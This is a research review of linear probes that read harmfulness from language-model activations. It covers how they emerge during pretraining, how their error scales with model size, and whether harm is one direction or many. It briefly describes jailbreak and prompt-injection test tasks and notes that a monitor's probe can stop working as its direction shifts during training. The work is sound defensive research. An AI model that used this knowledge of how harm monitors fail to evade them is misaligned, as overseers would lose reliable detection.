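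- **Role:** a judge accepts a gift to free an *innocent* prisoner, or a *guilty* one.

A list of 47 banned words, including "murder" and "torture", kept the strongest vocabulary out of these pairs. For comparison, 210 other pairs differ in sentiment ("excellent food" and "terrible food"), and another 210 contrast grammatical with ungrammatical sentences.

For every dataset, the probe took as input a sentence's average token activation at each of the model's 16 layers. The threshold for onset is an average accuracy of 0.70 across the layers. The word-count column gives the accuracy of a bag-of-words baseline.

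| Pairs differ in | Word-count accuracy | Onset (step) | Onset (tokens) | Probe accuracy at 76 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One moral word | 0.86 | 1,000 | 2.1 billion | 0.96 |
| Sentiment | 0.80 | 2,000 | 4.2 billion | 0.98 |
| Moral combination | 0.63 | 5,000 | 10.6 billion | 0.77 |
| Grammar | 0.59 | 6,000 | 12.7 billion | 0.77 |

The onsets follow exactly the same order as the word-count column, with earlier onsets for datasets that are easier for a word counter. They therefore don't establish that the model learns moral words first, then sentiment, then moral context and finally grammar. Reblitz-Richardson accepts that the order alone can't separate moral understanding from vocabulary.

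Another problem with the first onset is that the probe for moral words had an accuracy of 0.76 at step 1,000, which passes the threshold of 0.70 but is worse than the word counter's 0.86. Another run of the same probe scored 0.73 at step 1,000 and 0.94 at step 4,000. If onset requires beating the word counter, it falls between these two steps, or between 2 and 8 billion tokens.

The onset for moral combinations is also only approximate. Reblitz-Richardson repeated the test with four random splits of the pairs. Two splits gave an onset at step 4,000 (about 8 billion tokens) and two at step 7,000 (about 15 billion tokens).

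### Transfer to a new kind of pair

Fitting the probe on three of the four kinds of pair and testing it on the fourth gives better evidence. If a probe learns from the motive pairs that "protect" is good and "humiliate" is bad, those weights don't help with the bread pairs, which contain neither word. A word-count classifier scored only 0.60 on this test. A probe can do much better only if the activations for different kinds of sentence share something related to moral valence (whether an act is good or bad).

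| Step | Tokens | Transfer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 2,000 | 4.2 billion | 0.67 |
| 5,000 | 10.6 billion | 0.78 |
| 9,000 | 19 billion | about 0.82 |
| 36,000 | 76 billion | 0.83 |
| Final | about 2.2 trillion | 0.85 |

The four datasets used to compare onset order differ in how well individual words predict the label. The transfer test uses the same sentences at every checkpoint, so this stays constant and the rise from 0.55 to 0.82 must come from changes in the model. At the final checkpoint, the probe did almost as well on a kind of pair it had never seen (0.85) as on new pairs of the kinds it was trained on (0.86).

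The pleasantness of the words is still a simpler explanation than moral judgement. "Protect", "safe" and "innocent" are all pleasant words, and "humiliate", "hurt" and "guilty" are unpleasant ones. The sentiment probe's early onset suggests that pretraining gives pleasant words related vectors. If so, a probe that measured only pleasantness could transfer from one kind of pair to another, which a word-count classifier couldn't do.

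The target pairs are the best evidence against this explanation. "Hungry" is hardly a more pleasant word than "wealthy", and another pair contrasts giving a coat to a shivering child with giving it to a bored heir. At the final checkpoint, transfer accuracy was at least 0.80 for every kind of pair, including target pairs. Reblitz-Richardson puts more weight on the role pairs, because word counts do worst on them while the probe transfers at 0.81. That argument seems weaker, since "innocent" and "guilty" differ so plainly in tone. An averaged-word-vector baseline would help settle the matter.

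The bad sentence in a pair can also be odd English. One describes someone keeping a secret about a surprise "to keep his sister hurt today". Language models learn to predict which wordings are unusual, so a probe might partly detect the oddness rather than the harmfulness. With only 50 pairs of each kind, a few such sentences could affect the results, and the small differences between the last three rows of the table probably don't mean much.

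### Moral valence and harm

Moral valence is close to harmfulness but not the same. Giving bread to a wealthy stranger instead of a hungry one may be wrong, but it is unlikely to count as harmful in a safety dataset. A request for bomb-making instructions describes no immoral act, but it is harmful because of what someone could do with the answer. The moral pairs are also statements about other people, while most safety data consists of requests, so transfer between kinds of moral statement doesn't guarantee transfer to requests.

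Some of the single-word pairs are more directly about harm. Reblitz-Richardson drew the pairs from six moral categories, one of which, care and harm, has 40 pairs. In this category, the best layer classified 14 of 16 test sentences correctly at step 1,000 and all 16 at step 2,000 (4.2 billion tokens). But picking the best of 16 layers on such a small test inflates the score, and even the untrained network got 11 right. All six categories reached a perfect score by step 3,000, and the differences between them are too small to tell which became readable first.

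AUROC on Maruyama and Pace's matched prompts also rose during pretraining. Unlike the moral combinations, these prompts are actual requests, but context matters less in them because a single word decides the label.

### How much the date depends on the criterion

The transfer results show that the onset depends on how it is measured. Moral combinations would have an onset of no more than 4.2 billion tokens with a threshold of 0.65, and between 10.6 and 19 billion with a threshold of 0.80. Even at the same threshold of 0.70, the transfer probe passes at step 3,000, while the ordinary probe in the earlier table passes at step 5,000, even though transfer is the harder test. This is probably because the earlier figure averages over all 16 layers, including those that carry little of the signal. The most readable layers settled in the middle of the network, at layers 8 to 10.

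Some signals become readable more abruptly than others. Accuracy on moral words and sentiment jumped within about one checkpoint interval, whereas accuracy on moral combinations and grammar rose over several thousand steps. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that a model can pick up moral words and sentiment from which words occur near each other, but has to relate several words in a sentence for moral combinations and grammar. This explanation is plausible, but one run of one model can't establish it.

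Tokens may also be the wrong unit. In both OLMo 2 models, most of the rise had happened by about step 10,000, which is 21 billion tokens in the smaller model and 42 billion in the larger. Developers usually start training with very small updates and increase their size over the first few thousand steps, so early on the number of updates may matter as much as the amount of text. The agreement could equally be a coincidence, because the two series use different data and different measures.

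### Gains that come late

The probe for moral words stayed near 0.95 accuracy from step 4,000 onwards. This plateau may reflect a limit of the test more than a limit of the model, because accuracy that high leaves little room for measurable improvement. It therefore doesn't show whether the representation became more robust after that step.

Wu and Wei used a harder test, though it concerns truth rather than harm. Each pair consists of two short factual statements, one true and one false, such as that a man served in the United States Army and that he served in the Marine Corps. At each checkpoint, they fitted a probe on the last token to a million labelled examples. They tested it on types of fact that were not in the training data, so a probe trained only on birthplaces, for example, might be tested on record labels.

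| Checkpoint | Probe error, OLMo 3 7B | Probe error, OLMo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Early in stage 1 | 0.286 (step 10,000) | 0.177 (step 15,000) |
| End of stage 1 | 0.151 | 0.103 |
| Released base model | 0.111 | 0.072 |

In the 7B model, probe error fell by almost half between step 10,000 and the end of stage 1, the first and main part of pretraining for these models. It fell by about another quarter before release. At the end of stage 1, the 7B model had a lower error than the 32B model at step 15,000, so more training can make up for a smaller model, at least on this task. Wu and Wei suggest that a single law might cover both size and training length.

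Wu and Wei give these checkpoints in steps. If OLMo 3 7B processed as many tokens per step as OLMo 2 7B, step 10,000 would come after about 42 billion tokens. Reblitz-Richardson estimates about 10 trillion tokens for 1.4 million steps, which would put step 10,000 at about 70 billion tokens. On either estimate, truth probes improved greatly after the point when OLMo 2 7B had made about three quarters of its gain in F1 on harmful prompts.

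Harmfulness may not follow the same course as truth. A model can recognise that a statement about an obscure person is false only if it has learned the relevant fact, and it keeps encountering new facts throughout pretraining. The late fall in error on the truth pairs could largely reflect this added knowledge. Recognising most harmful requests takes much less knowledge, since ordinary text often mentions the dangers of bombs and poisons. Results for requests that depend on specialised knowledge, such as which harmless-looking chemicals are dangerous when combined, might look more like those for the truth pairs.

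Wu and Wei's General harm pairs would be a good way to find out when harmfulness becomes readable, but the checkpoint experiment used only truth pairs. Reblitz-Richardson hasn't yet run the moral combinations on OLMo 3 7B. That test could show whether the plateau of 0.77 reflects a limit of the small model or of the probe, but it would need earlier checkpoints to date an onset. The 20 checkpoints that Reblitz-Richardson used for other probes on that model are about 74,000 steps apart on average.

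Testing another model family would also help, because the best-controlled results here all come from OLMo models, which share much of their design. Reblitz-Richardson names Pythia, an older family with public checkpoints, as one candidate. Computing power is unlikely to be the obstacle, since all of Reblitz-Richardson's main experiments together took about six hours on a laptop.

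## How small a model can separate harmful from harmless?

Probes can separate typical harmful requests from typical harmless ones almost perfectly in models with only half a billion parameters. At that size, they make many more errors when the two kinds of request share most of their words, but these errors become steadily rarer as models grow. There is no good evidence of a minimum size, although few researchers have looked below half a billion parameters.

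### High scores from small models

Llorente-Saguer studied 12 models of 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters from four families, each with a base model and two post-trained versions. Llorente-Saguer fitted each direction to 200 prompts from AdvBench and Alpaca, then tested it on 670 other harmful prompts and 750 other harmless ones. The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench (another collection of harmful requests), and the harmless ones came from Alpaca and XSTest.

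The earlier figures for the best method, an AUROC of 0.982 and a 79.7% catch rate at 1% false alarms, are averages over all 12 models. The table shows the results for the four base models. Width, also called the hidden dimension, is the number of values in each activation.

| Base model | Width | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 896 | 0.987 | 83.6% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 1,024 | 0.987 | 84.0% |
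| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,048 | 0.980 | 81.9% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1,152 | 0.970 | 71.3% |

The smallest model ties for the highest AUROC, and a model about twice its size has the lowest. Llorente-Saguer also ran the simpler difference-of-means probe on larger Qwen3.5 models. Among the base models, AUROC changed little over an elevenfold increase in size, from 0.987 at 0.8 billion parameters to 0.986 at 2 billion, 0.979 at 4 billion and 0.992 at 9 billion. This probe also needed few examples, because it stopped improving at about 50 prompts of each kind.

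The choice of prompts probably explains much of this success. Llorente-Saguer didn't include a word-count baseline, and Wang and colleagues found that word counts alone classify similar pairs of datasets well. Even a random direction in activation space had an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.74 on these prompts when its sign was chosen to give the better score, so some broad difference between the harmful and harmless prompts must affect many directions. That difference could be prompt length, because these probes use each coordinate's largest value across all tokens, and a longer prompt has more chances to produce a large value.

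HarmBench prompts were easier to separate from the harmless XSTest prompts (0.979) than from Alpaca (0.961), even though the alarming words in the XSTest prompts should have made this harder. This is evidence that the probes weren't just reacting to alarming words. But the test left out the harmful half of XSTest, so a probe could still have relied on style. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos used both halves, and AUROC was lower even though the models were much larger. The two studies fitted their probes differently, but the comparison suggests that the choice of prompts can matter more than a large difference in model size.

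### Harder tasks for 20 models

Wu and Wei wanted tasks on which probes would still have room to improve. They probed 20 base models from five families, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and trained each probe on between 32 and a million labelled examples. All six of their tasks use minimal pairs, and four of them concern harm:

- **General harm:** the pairs described earlier, such as the requests about banknotes and stage money.
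- **Jailbreak:** similar pairs inside text that pushes a model to comply, such as a role-play instruction. In a fifth of the test prompts, an encoding disguises the request instead, for example by replacing letters with digits.
- **Prompt injection:** the same kind of pairs inside material that an AI agent might read, such as an email or a web page.
- **Policy violation:** a piece of content next to a rule that it breaks, and the same content next to a rule that it doesn't break.

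The other two tasks are the truth pairs described earlier and a set of conversations in which an assistant agrees with a true or false claim.

Most of the results below come from a probe that reads every layer at every token. It averages each token's score with those of its neighbours and uses the highest average as the score for the whole text.

### The size law

Wu and Wei first measured how the error changes with size when labels are plentiful. With a million labels, probe error on the truth pairs fell from 0.18 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.056 for the largest. When they plotted error against size with both axes on a log scale, the seven models lay close to a straight line, which means that the error follows a power law:

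E(N) = A N^(−α).

Here N is the number of parameters in billions, and E(N) is the lowest probe error a model of that size reaches, which Wu and Wei call its floor. The constant A is the floor at one billion parameters, and α sets how quickly the floor falls as models grow.

For the truth pairs, A = 0.15 and α = 0.22. Doubling a model's size multiplies the error floor by 2^(−0.22), or 0.86, which is a 14% drop. Halving the floor requires a model about 23 times as large.

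### The label law

With fewer labels, a probe's error lies somewhere between its floor and 0.5, the error of guessing. Wu and Wei describe this with a second law:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N).

D is the number of labelled examples, and B is a constant that sets how many labels a probe needs. The fraction on the right is the share of the gap between guessing and the floor that remains. It equals 1 when there are no labels and approaches 0 as labels accumulate. Because D is multiplied by √N, a probe on a larger model needs fewer labels to close the same share of the gap.

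For the truth pairs, B = 3,400. The smallest Qwen2.5 model has 0.49 billion parameters, so with 10,000 labels the calculation is:

1. The floor is 0.15 × 0.49^(−0.22) = 0.176.
2. The distance from guessing to the floor is 0.5 − 0.176 = 0.324.
3. The share still to cover is 3,400 / (3,400 + 10,000 × 0.7) = 0.327.
4. The error is 0.176 + 0.324 × 0.327 = 0.28.

The 7B model has 7.62 billion parameters and an error floor of 0.096. Its probe still has 11% of the distance to that floor to cover, so its error is 0.14. The gap in error between the two models is therefore also 0.14. About 0.08 of it comes from the larger model's lower floor, and about 0.06 comes from its probe getting closer to the floor with the same labels. So when labels are scarce, a small model's poor score partly reflects the probe's lack of training data, and the model may hold more information than the score suggests.

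Wu and Wei also fitted each model separately to find how many labels its probe needs to get halfway from guessing to the floor. The 0.5B model needs about 8,200 labels and the 72B model about 240. The law with a single value of B gives roughly 4,900 and 400, so it understates the largest model's advantage. A larger model doesn't always need fewer labels, since the 7B model needs about 2,100 and the 3B model only about 980. Across all 70 measurements, the law is typically off by 0.03 and at worst by 0.115.

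### What the laws give for harm

The constants differ considerably between tasks. The table gives the published values for the Qwen2.5 family and floors calculated from them. All measured errors are within 0.023 of these lines.

| Task | A | α | B | Floor, 0.5B | Floor, 7B | Floor, 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 0.054 | 0.412 | 112 | 0.072 | 0.023 | 0.009 |
| Prompt injection | 0.093 | 0.189 | 111 | 0.106 | 0.063 | 0.041 |
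| Policy violation | 0.129 | 0.162 | 2,388 | 0.145 | 0.093 | 0.064 |
| Jailbreak | 0.172 | 0.207 | 2,135 | 0.199 | 0.113 | 0.071 |
| Truth | 0.147 | 0.216 | 3,427 | 0.171 | 0.095 | 0.058 |

General harm has the lowest floors. At 0.5 billion parameters, its floor corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.93, so even a very small model holds a lot of information about harm that doesn't depend on obvious vocabulary. General harm also has the largest α. Its floor at 72 billion parameters is about an eighth of its floor at 0.5 billion, and a model only about five times as large has half the error.

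Most of this improvement probably comes from larger models better representing how words combine. Vocabulary alone can't easily explain it, because every model received the same requests. A wider activation might let a probe identify individual words more exactly, but because of how the pairs are constructed, word counts give comparatively little information about which requests are harmful.

Disguising the request makes the task much harder for a small model. At 0.5 billion parameters, the floor rises from 0.07 for plain requests to 0.11 for prompt injection and 0.20 for jailbreaks, even though all three tasks use similar pairs. A small model may be unable to decode some disguised requests.

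Scores on policy violation improve least with model size. Wu and Wei suspect that its labels are noisier than the others because they mix human votes, listed categories and language model judgements. Wrong labels would limit even a perfect model's score, which could make size look less important than it is.

In practice, model size affects how many labels a probe needs to reach an error of 0.10, or an AUROC of 0.90. These counts are measured, and a dash means that a million labels weren't enough.

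| Qwen2.5 model | Width | General harm | Prompt injection | Policy violation | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 896 | 560,000 | – | – | – |
| 1.5B | 1,536 | 7,100 | 270,000 | – | – |
| 3B | 2,048 | 1,400 | 15,000 | 410,000 | – |
| 7B | 3,584 | 920 | 8,200 | 220,000 | – |
| 14B | 5,120 | 460 | 5,300 | 150,000 | 96,000 |
| 32B | 5,120 | 350 | 2,400 | 110,000 | 29,000 |
| 72B | 8,192 | 120 | 1,300 | 88,000 | 20,000 |

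The label law fits the General harm task poorly, so these measurements are a better guide for that task. With 3,200 labels, the law predicts an error of 0.09 for the 0.5B model, but the measured error was 0.15. The error falls more gradually as labels are added than the law predicts.

### Size matters more in some families

The fitted line shows error falling as model size increases for every combination of task and family, but the rate varies. On the truth pairs, each doubling of model size multiplies the error by 0.76 in Qwen3.5, 0.79 in Gemma 4, 0.86 in Qwen2.5, 0.89 in OLMo 3 and 0.93 in Ministral 3. The last two figures are less certain because Wu and Wei had only two sizes of OLMo 3 and three of Ministral 3.

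A small model from one family can match a much larger one from another. The line for Qwen3.5 gives an error of about 0.055 at 9 billion parameters, which Qwen2.5 reaches only at 72 billion. Parameter count is therefore a rough guide across families, and a minimum size found in one family may not apply to another. The families differ in training data, design and size, and these results can't show which difference is responsible.

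### The same model in both studies

Both studies tested the base model Qwen2.5 0.5B, but their results differ. Llorente-Saguer's probe reached an AUROC of 0.987 with 200 labelled prompts. On General harm, Wu and Wei's probe needed about 600 labels to reach 0.80 and 560,000 to reach 0.90.

Since the model is the same, the difference must come from the prompts or the probe. The all-layer probe has 21,504 weights on this model, while a single direction has 896, so the all-layer probe may need more labels. That could explain part of the gap at 600 labels, but it could hardly explain the gap at 560,000. The prompts are probably the main reason, since minimal pairs remove most of the differences in topic and style that separate AdvBench from Alpaca.

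The layers at which a probe succeeds also indicate how hard a task is. In three of Llorente-Saguer's four families, AUROC was already above 0.92 in the early layers, before the model had done much to combine words. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports a similar result for six moral categories in OLMo 2 1B, where first-layer probes correctly classified 15 or 16 of the 16 test examples in each category. By contrast, Wu and Wei's last-token probe on the truth pairs was close to guessing at the first layer, with an error between 0.40 and 0.48 for every size of Qwen2.5. A task that a probe can solve from the first layer is of little use for measuring the benefits of a larger model.

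Qwen2.5 is the exception among the model families Llorente-Saguer tested. Its projection probes fell below 0.80 between layers 2 and 20, while a probe based on the angle between activations stayed above 0.95. The choice of layer or probe can therefore make a small model seem much worse at separating harmful from harmless inputs than it is.

Easy prompts can also hide an effect of size. If the error on AdvBench and Alpaca had fallen as quickly as the truth error does in Qwen3.5, it would have dropped by about 60% between 0.8 and 9 billion parameters. The observed error was 0.013 at 0.8 billion, 0.021 at 4 billion and 0.008 at 9 billion. When errors are this low, a few ambiguous prompts can affect them more than model size does.

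### Does a model need 2,000 dimensions?

Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025) argue in *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* that there is a point at which a concept suddenly becomes readable, whereas a smooth power law has no such point. They hypothesize that a model needs sufficiently wide activations to represent an abstract concept along a line.

Teo and colleagues tested models of different widths with prompts about positive and negative emotions, such as receiving a message from a crush or waiting for someone who never turns up. They chose emotion instead of harm because the smaller models had no safety-trained versions, and they considered the two concepts similarly complex. Probes were clearly more accurate on models with a width above 2,000 than on narrower ones. In plots of the activations, the two kinds of prompt formed distinct clusters only in models with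 a width above 3,000.

Harmfulness doesn't seem to have such a threshold. Three of the four base models in Llorente-Saguer's study have widths of 1,152 or less, and probes separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of at least 0.97. This result shows only that a width of 2,000 isn't necessary for easy prompts like the ones tested.

Wu and Wei's tasks are a better test. The width of Qwen2.5 passes 2,000 between the 1.5B and 3B models, so a threshold at that width should bend the line of errors. On General harm, however, the error of every model from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters lies within 0.012 of a single power law. The 14B and 32B models have the same width, but the 32B model reached an error of 0.10 with fewer labels on all six tasks. Probes can therefore improve without any increase in width, though the 32B model has more layers for the probe to read, 64 instead of 48.

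The apparent threshold in the emotion experiment may come from how the experiment was designed. Teo and colleagues probed only the last layer, which puts small models at a disadvantage. When Wu and Wei compared layers on the truth pairs, using the last layer instead of the best one added about 0.085 to the error of the 0.5B and 1.5B models, 0.056 for the 3B model and 0.018 for the 72B model. A last-layer probe would therefore exaggerate the difference between models on either side of a width of 2,000. The models in the emotion experiment also came from different families, so they differed in more than width.

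A fixed error target can also make a gradual change look like a threshold. With 1,000 labels and a target error of 0.10 on General harm, the 7B model meets the target and the 3B model does not. With 10,000 labels, the cutoff falls between the 0.5B and 1.5B models. The 0.5B model needs 560,000 labels, mainly because the target is so close to its error floor.

Teo and colleagues also give a theoretical argument, in which they bound the flexibility of linear classifiers by a quantity proportional to √(d/n) for n examples with activations of width d. They expect harmful and harmless prompts to be harder to separate with a straight boundary in a narrower model, because less flexible classifiers can fit fewer patterns. But more flexible classifiers are also better able to fit random labels, so if flexibility were the only difference between models, a wider one would usually need more examples before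 its probe worked on new prompts. Wu and Wei instead found that between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, the number of labels needed to get halfway to the floor fell from 8,200 to 240, even though the number of weights in the all-layer probe grew thirtyfold. Larger models must therefore arrange the relevant information so that it is easier to find.

In a more direct experiment, Teo and colleagues passed activations through a narrower layer inside three 7-billion-parameter assistants. Probes for harmful prompts became less accurate on all three, though only slightly on one. But the researchers had also fine-tuned the narrowed models on refusals, and they compared the probes only with those on the original models, so the drop could come from the fine-tuning as well as the narrower layer.

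Separation may still improve gradually with width. Across model families, Wu and Wei could predict probe error about equally well from width and from parameter count, because the two usually grow together. Teo and colleagues found that Qwen2 0.5B separates harmful from safe prompts less clearly than larger models do, which would be expected whether separation improves smoothly or jumps at a threshold.

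### Below half a billion parameters

Wu and Wei's smallest model has 0.49 billion parameters, and there is no comparable series for harm below that size. Older studies of single models show that some related information can be read from smaller models.

BERT is an early language model trained to fill in missing words, and its standard versions have about 0.11 and 0.34 billion parameters. *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021) reports a "moral direction" in BERT's activation space. The study put phrases describing actions into sentence templates, computed a moral score for each phrase, and found that a single direction captured the scores. This suggests that models of this size distinguish actions people approve of from actions they condemn. However, phrases such as "kill people" contain loaded words, so the result is closer to the easy moral pairs in the previous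 section than to the harder combinations.

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted a linear toxicity probe to GPT-2, a family whose smallest version has about 0.12 billion parameters. The training data came from 561,808 online comments labelled for toxicity, and the probe used the average activation at the last layer. The study then searched the feed-forward layers for weight vectors pointing in nearly the same direction as the probe, to find the parts of the model that promote toxic text. But online insults often contain telltale words, so the probe may need little context to recognise them.

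The smallest model tested in *Lightweight Safety Classification Using Pruned Language Models* (Sawtell, Masterman and colleagues, 2024) was DeBERTa, a relative of BERT with 184 million parameters. Using this model, a linear classifier with 769 weights detected prompt injections with an F1 of 0.98. But the company ProtectAI had already fine-tuned this copy of DeBERTa to detect prompt injections, so the result can't show what pretraining alone produces.

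The smallest model that Sawtell and colleagues used to detect unsafe content was the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 0.5B. A probe on this model scored an F1 of 0.95, compared with 0.96 for a probe on a safety model with 8 billion parameters. However, all the unsafe texts came from one collection of harmful questions and all the safe texts from a collection of real conversations, so the high score could partly reflect differences between the sources. The small gap between the models is therefore weak evidence that size doesn't matter.

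Studies of other concepts give some idea of what happens in much smaller models. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) tested 25 models on 67 sets of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Probes succeeded on 13.4% of the sets in Pythia-14m (14 million parameters), at least 40% in every other model, and 94% in Qwen3 14B. Model size was the best predictor of success. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) probed for whether a model can recall a fact correctly and found steady gains across Pythia models with 70 million, 1.4 billion, 6.9 billion and 12 billion parameters.

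The size law for General harm predicts an error floor of about 0.16 at 70 million parameters and 0.31 at 14 million, or AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.69. These are guesses, because both sizes are well outside the range of the data. The law must fail for very small models, since below about 5 million parameters it predicts an error worse than guessing. It may fail at larger sizes too, because Wu and Wei count the table of token vectors in a model's size, and that table tends to take up a larger share of a small model. Pythia has public models at 14 and 70 million parameters, so researchers could check these predictions by running the General harm pairs on them.

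## Is harmfulness one direction or many, and how robust is it?

Different kinds of harmful request share a direction that separates them from harmless text, but each kind also has its own differences from harmless text. The shared direction looks more or less dominant depending on the examples and on how researchers extract the activations. It also shifts during training. Evidence on robustness is more limited, partly because the most detailed measurements turned out to reflect mainly the size of the activations.

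### One boundary, many harms

If a linear probe separates harmful from harmless text, a flat boundary runs between the two groups. The harmful examples may have nothing in common except being on the same side of that boundary.

Suppose a model's activations consist of two numbers, with violent requests at (2, 0), fraudulent ones at (0, 2) and harmless ones at (0, 0). The directions for violence and fraud are at right angles, so the model represents the two harms as unrelated. The average harmful request is at (1, 1), so the difference between the harmful and harmless means is w = (1, 1). The dot product with w is 2 for every harmful request and 0 for every harmless one, so w separates them perfectly.

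Subtracting each activation's component along (1, 1) moves violent requests to (1, −1) and fraudulent ones to (−1, 1), while harmless ones stay at (0, 0), exactly between them. No linear probe can then separate harmful from harmless requests, but a probe with w = (1, −1) still separates violent requests from harmless ones.

A successful probe therefore can't show that harmfulness is a single quantity, and neither can the failure of new probes after the first probe's direction is removed. Fitting a direction for each kind of harm and measuring the angles between them is more informative. Researchers usually report the cosine of the angle, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Even unrelated harms have a positive cosine with the general direction, because that direction averages over them. With seven unrelated harms of equal strength, each cosine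 would be 1/√7, or about 0.38.

### Fifty-five probes

Shah and colleagues fitted a logistic probe for each of 55 kinds of harm, from racial hate to employment scams, in the instruction-tuned models Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B. At each layer, they applied singular value decomposition to the 55 weight vectors to find the directions that account for most of the vectors' total squared length. In Llama, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of that total at every layer except the second-to-last. The pattern in Qwen2 was similar, with somewhat lower percentages.

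If all 55 vectors had the same length and the same angle between every pair, a share of 95% would put any two within about 18° of each other, making them almost the same probe. The words that trigger the probes also suggest that they are very similar. Shah and colleagues ranked the words in 300 snippets of web text by probe score. The top ten for the weapons probe at layer 16 and the top ten for the data theft probe at layer 19 shared nine words, including "Halifax", "spokesman" and "the".

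This looks like strong evidence for one harmfulness direction, but the design of the experiment favours that result. Every probe contrasted ten harmful prompts with ten from Alpaca, so anything that distinguishes the harmful collection from Alpaca, including style, affected all 55. Write the direction for harm *i* as

w_i = s + h_i,

where s is the difference from Alpaca that all the harms share and h_i is specific to one of them. If the specific parts have equal length and are at right angles to s and to one another, the cosine between any two directions is

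|s|² / (|s|² + |h|²).

When s is four times as long as each h_i, the cosine is 0.94. Nothing in this calculation requires s to be about harm.

The activations also contain information about harmfulness outside the main direction. For each kind of harm, Shah and colleagues removed the first probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. Mean accuracy fell only from 0.90 to 0.87 in Llama. The 55 new probes again resembled one another, with a single direction accounting for at least 84% of their squared length at every layer. So the harmful and harmless prompts differ along at least two shared dimensions. Both accuracies were measured on individual tokens, probably from the same few prompts as the training tokens, so they may overstate how well either set of probes would do on new prompts.

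If the model grouped related harms together, the probes for those harms should be especially similar. Shah and colleagues clustered the probes' weight vectors and compared the clusters with the dataset's broader groups of harms. They used a score that is about 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. The average was 0.0003, and the highest at any layer was 0.072. But ten prompts are very few for estimating a small specific part like h_i, so the clusters could be mostly noise.

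Shah and colleagues also compared removing only the main direction from Llama with removing all 55. In both cases, the share of safe answers to 100 harmful prompts rose from 89% to 91%. They take this as support for a single dimension, but a change of two answers is too small to tell the two interventions apart.

### Seven categories across training

Maruyama and Pace used up to 1,000 prompts per category, which should make differences between categories easier to measure. In OLMo 3 7B, the directions for the different categories never merged into one during training. Those for violence, non-violent crime, financial crime and drug abuse stayed fairly close together throughout, while privacy violation stayed apart, and hate speech and discrimination were usually in between.

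Most of this arrangement formed very early. Each category's cosine with the general harmfulness direction changed sharply between step 0 and about step 1,000, then stayed roughly flat for the rest of pretraining. The cosines between pairs of categories changed most between step 0 and step 100,000. Maruyama and Pace compared the pairs at only six checkpoints, with none between these two steps, so we can't tell from the pairwise results when in that interval the change happened.

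Part of the arrangement already existed at step 0, when the weights were random. A direction in an untrained network mostly reflects word frequencies, so two categories with similar vocabulary will have similar directions. Privacy's direction may differ from the others for the same reason, since a request for someone's home address probably shares few words with a request about drugs or weapons. Maruyama and Pace leave open whether the cause is the dataset, the way annotators labelled it or the model itself. Computing the seven directions from word counts alone would take little compute and would show how much of the arrangement requires a trained model.

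These directions also all use harmless prompts from Alpaca, so they have the same common part s as the 55 probes. That inflates the similarity between all the categories, but it can't easily explain why some pairs are closer than others. The differences in similarity between pairs are therefore better evidence about the structure of harm than the overall similarity, provided vocabulary doesn't explain them.

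### A direction that moves in blocks

The general direction moves during training, although the arrangement of the categories stays stable. Maruyama and Pace compared the direction across checkpoints and found three blocks: early and middle pretraining, late pretraining up to the finished base model, and post-training. Cosines were high within each block and dropped between blocks, with the largest drop at the start of instruction tuning. The boundaries within pretraining fall inside runs of evenly spaced checkpoints, so they are unlikely to be artifacts of uneven spacing.

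All seven categories followed nearly the same pattern. The average activation of the harmless prompts also moved in step with the harmful averages, so most of the movement probably has little to do with harm. If training rotated every activation in the same way, each direction would end up far from its earlier position, but the angles between categories would stay the same. This would explain how the categories can keep their arrangement while their directions shift. Maruyama and Pace haven't yet tested whether a single rotation accounts for the changes.

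Because the harmfulness direction moves during training, a monitor's probe from one stage may not work at another. Directions from steps 1,000 and 10,000 worked throughout pretraining but were less accurate on post-trained models. Directions from about step 80,000 onward, roughly 6% of the way through the first stage, worked on both later pretraining checkpoints and post-trained models.

However, these tests reused BeaverTails and Alpaca, and shared vocabulary can help a direction transfer. The direction from step 0 scored poorly on early checkpoints but well on later ones, even though a model with random weights can't have learned anything about harm.

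### A direction, not *the* direction

A harmfulness direction also depends on how researchers turn a prompt's many activations into one vector. Llorente-Saguer derived one direction from each coordinate's largest value across tokens and another from the last token alone, and the two were about 73° apart. Yet each direction also detected harmful prompts from vectors produced the other way, with AUROCs between 0.91 and nearly 1. The fitting method changed the direction much less. When both were fitted to the largest values, the difference-of-means direction and one tuned for AUROC were only about 9° apart on average.

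Directions this far apart can both work because a probe's accuracy depends on the gap between the two groups relative to the spread within each group. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, then

AUROC = Φ(gap / (√2 × spread)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. Imagine that harmful activations are on average 3 higher in their first number and 1 higher in their second, with a spread of 1 in the first and 1/3 in the second. The gap is three times the spread in both cases, so either number alone gives an AUROC of 0.98, although the two directions are at right angles.

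The largest-value vector can also combine coordinates from different tokens, so it may not match any activation that the model computed. The 73° angle could partly reflect the difference between recognising harm and preparing to refuse, because the last-token recipe is the standard way to find a refusal direction. Llorente-Saguer concludes that a probe finds a direction specific to one procedure, which may not be the feature the model uses. This seems right, and it means that angles between the directions for different harms are comparable only when the same procedure produced all the directions.

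Llorente-Saguer also argues that, for any one procedure, the signal is concentrated along the direction it finds. Removing the difference-of-means direction and fitting a new probe reduced average AUROC from about 0.99 to 0.60 for largest values and to 0.78 for the last token.

But the violence and fraud example shows why we should expect a large drop in probe accuracy even if harm has many parts. Removing the difference of means gives the two groups the same average, so every linear probe gives them the same average score, at least on the examples used to compute that difference. Shah and colleagues instead removed logistic weight vectors, which usually preserves part of the difference between the averages. That may be why their new probes lost so little accuracy.

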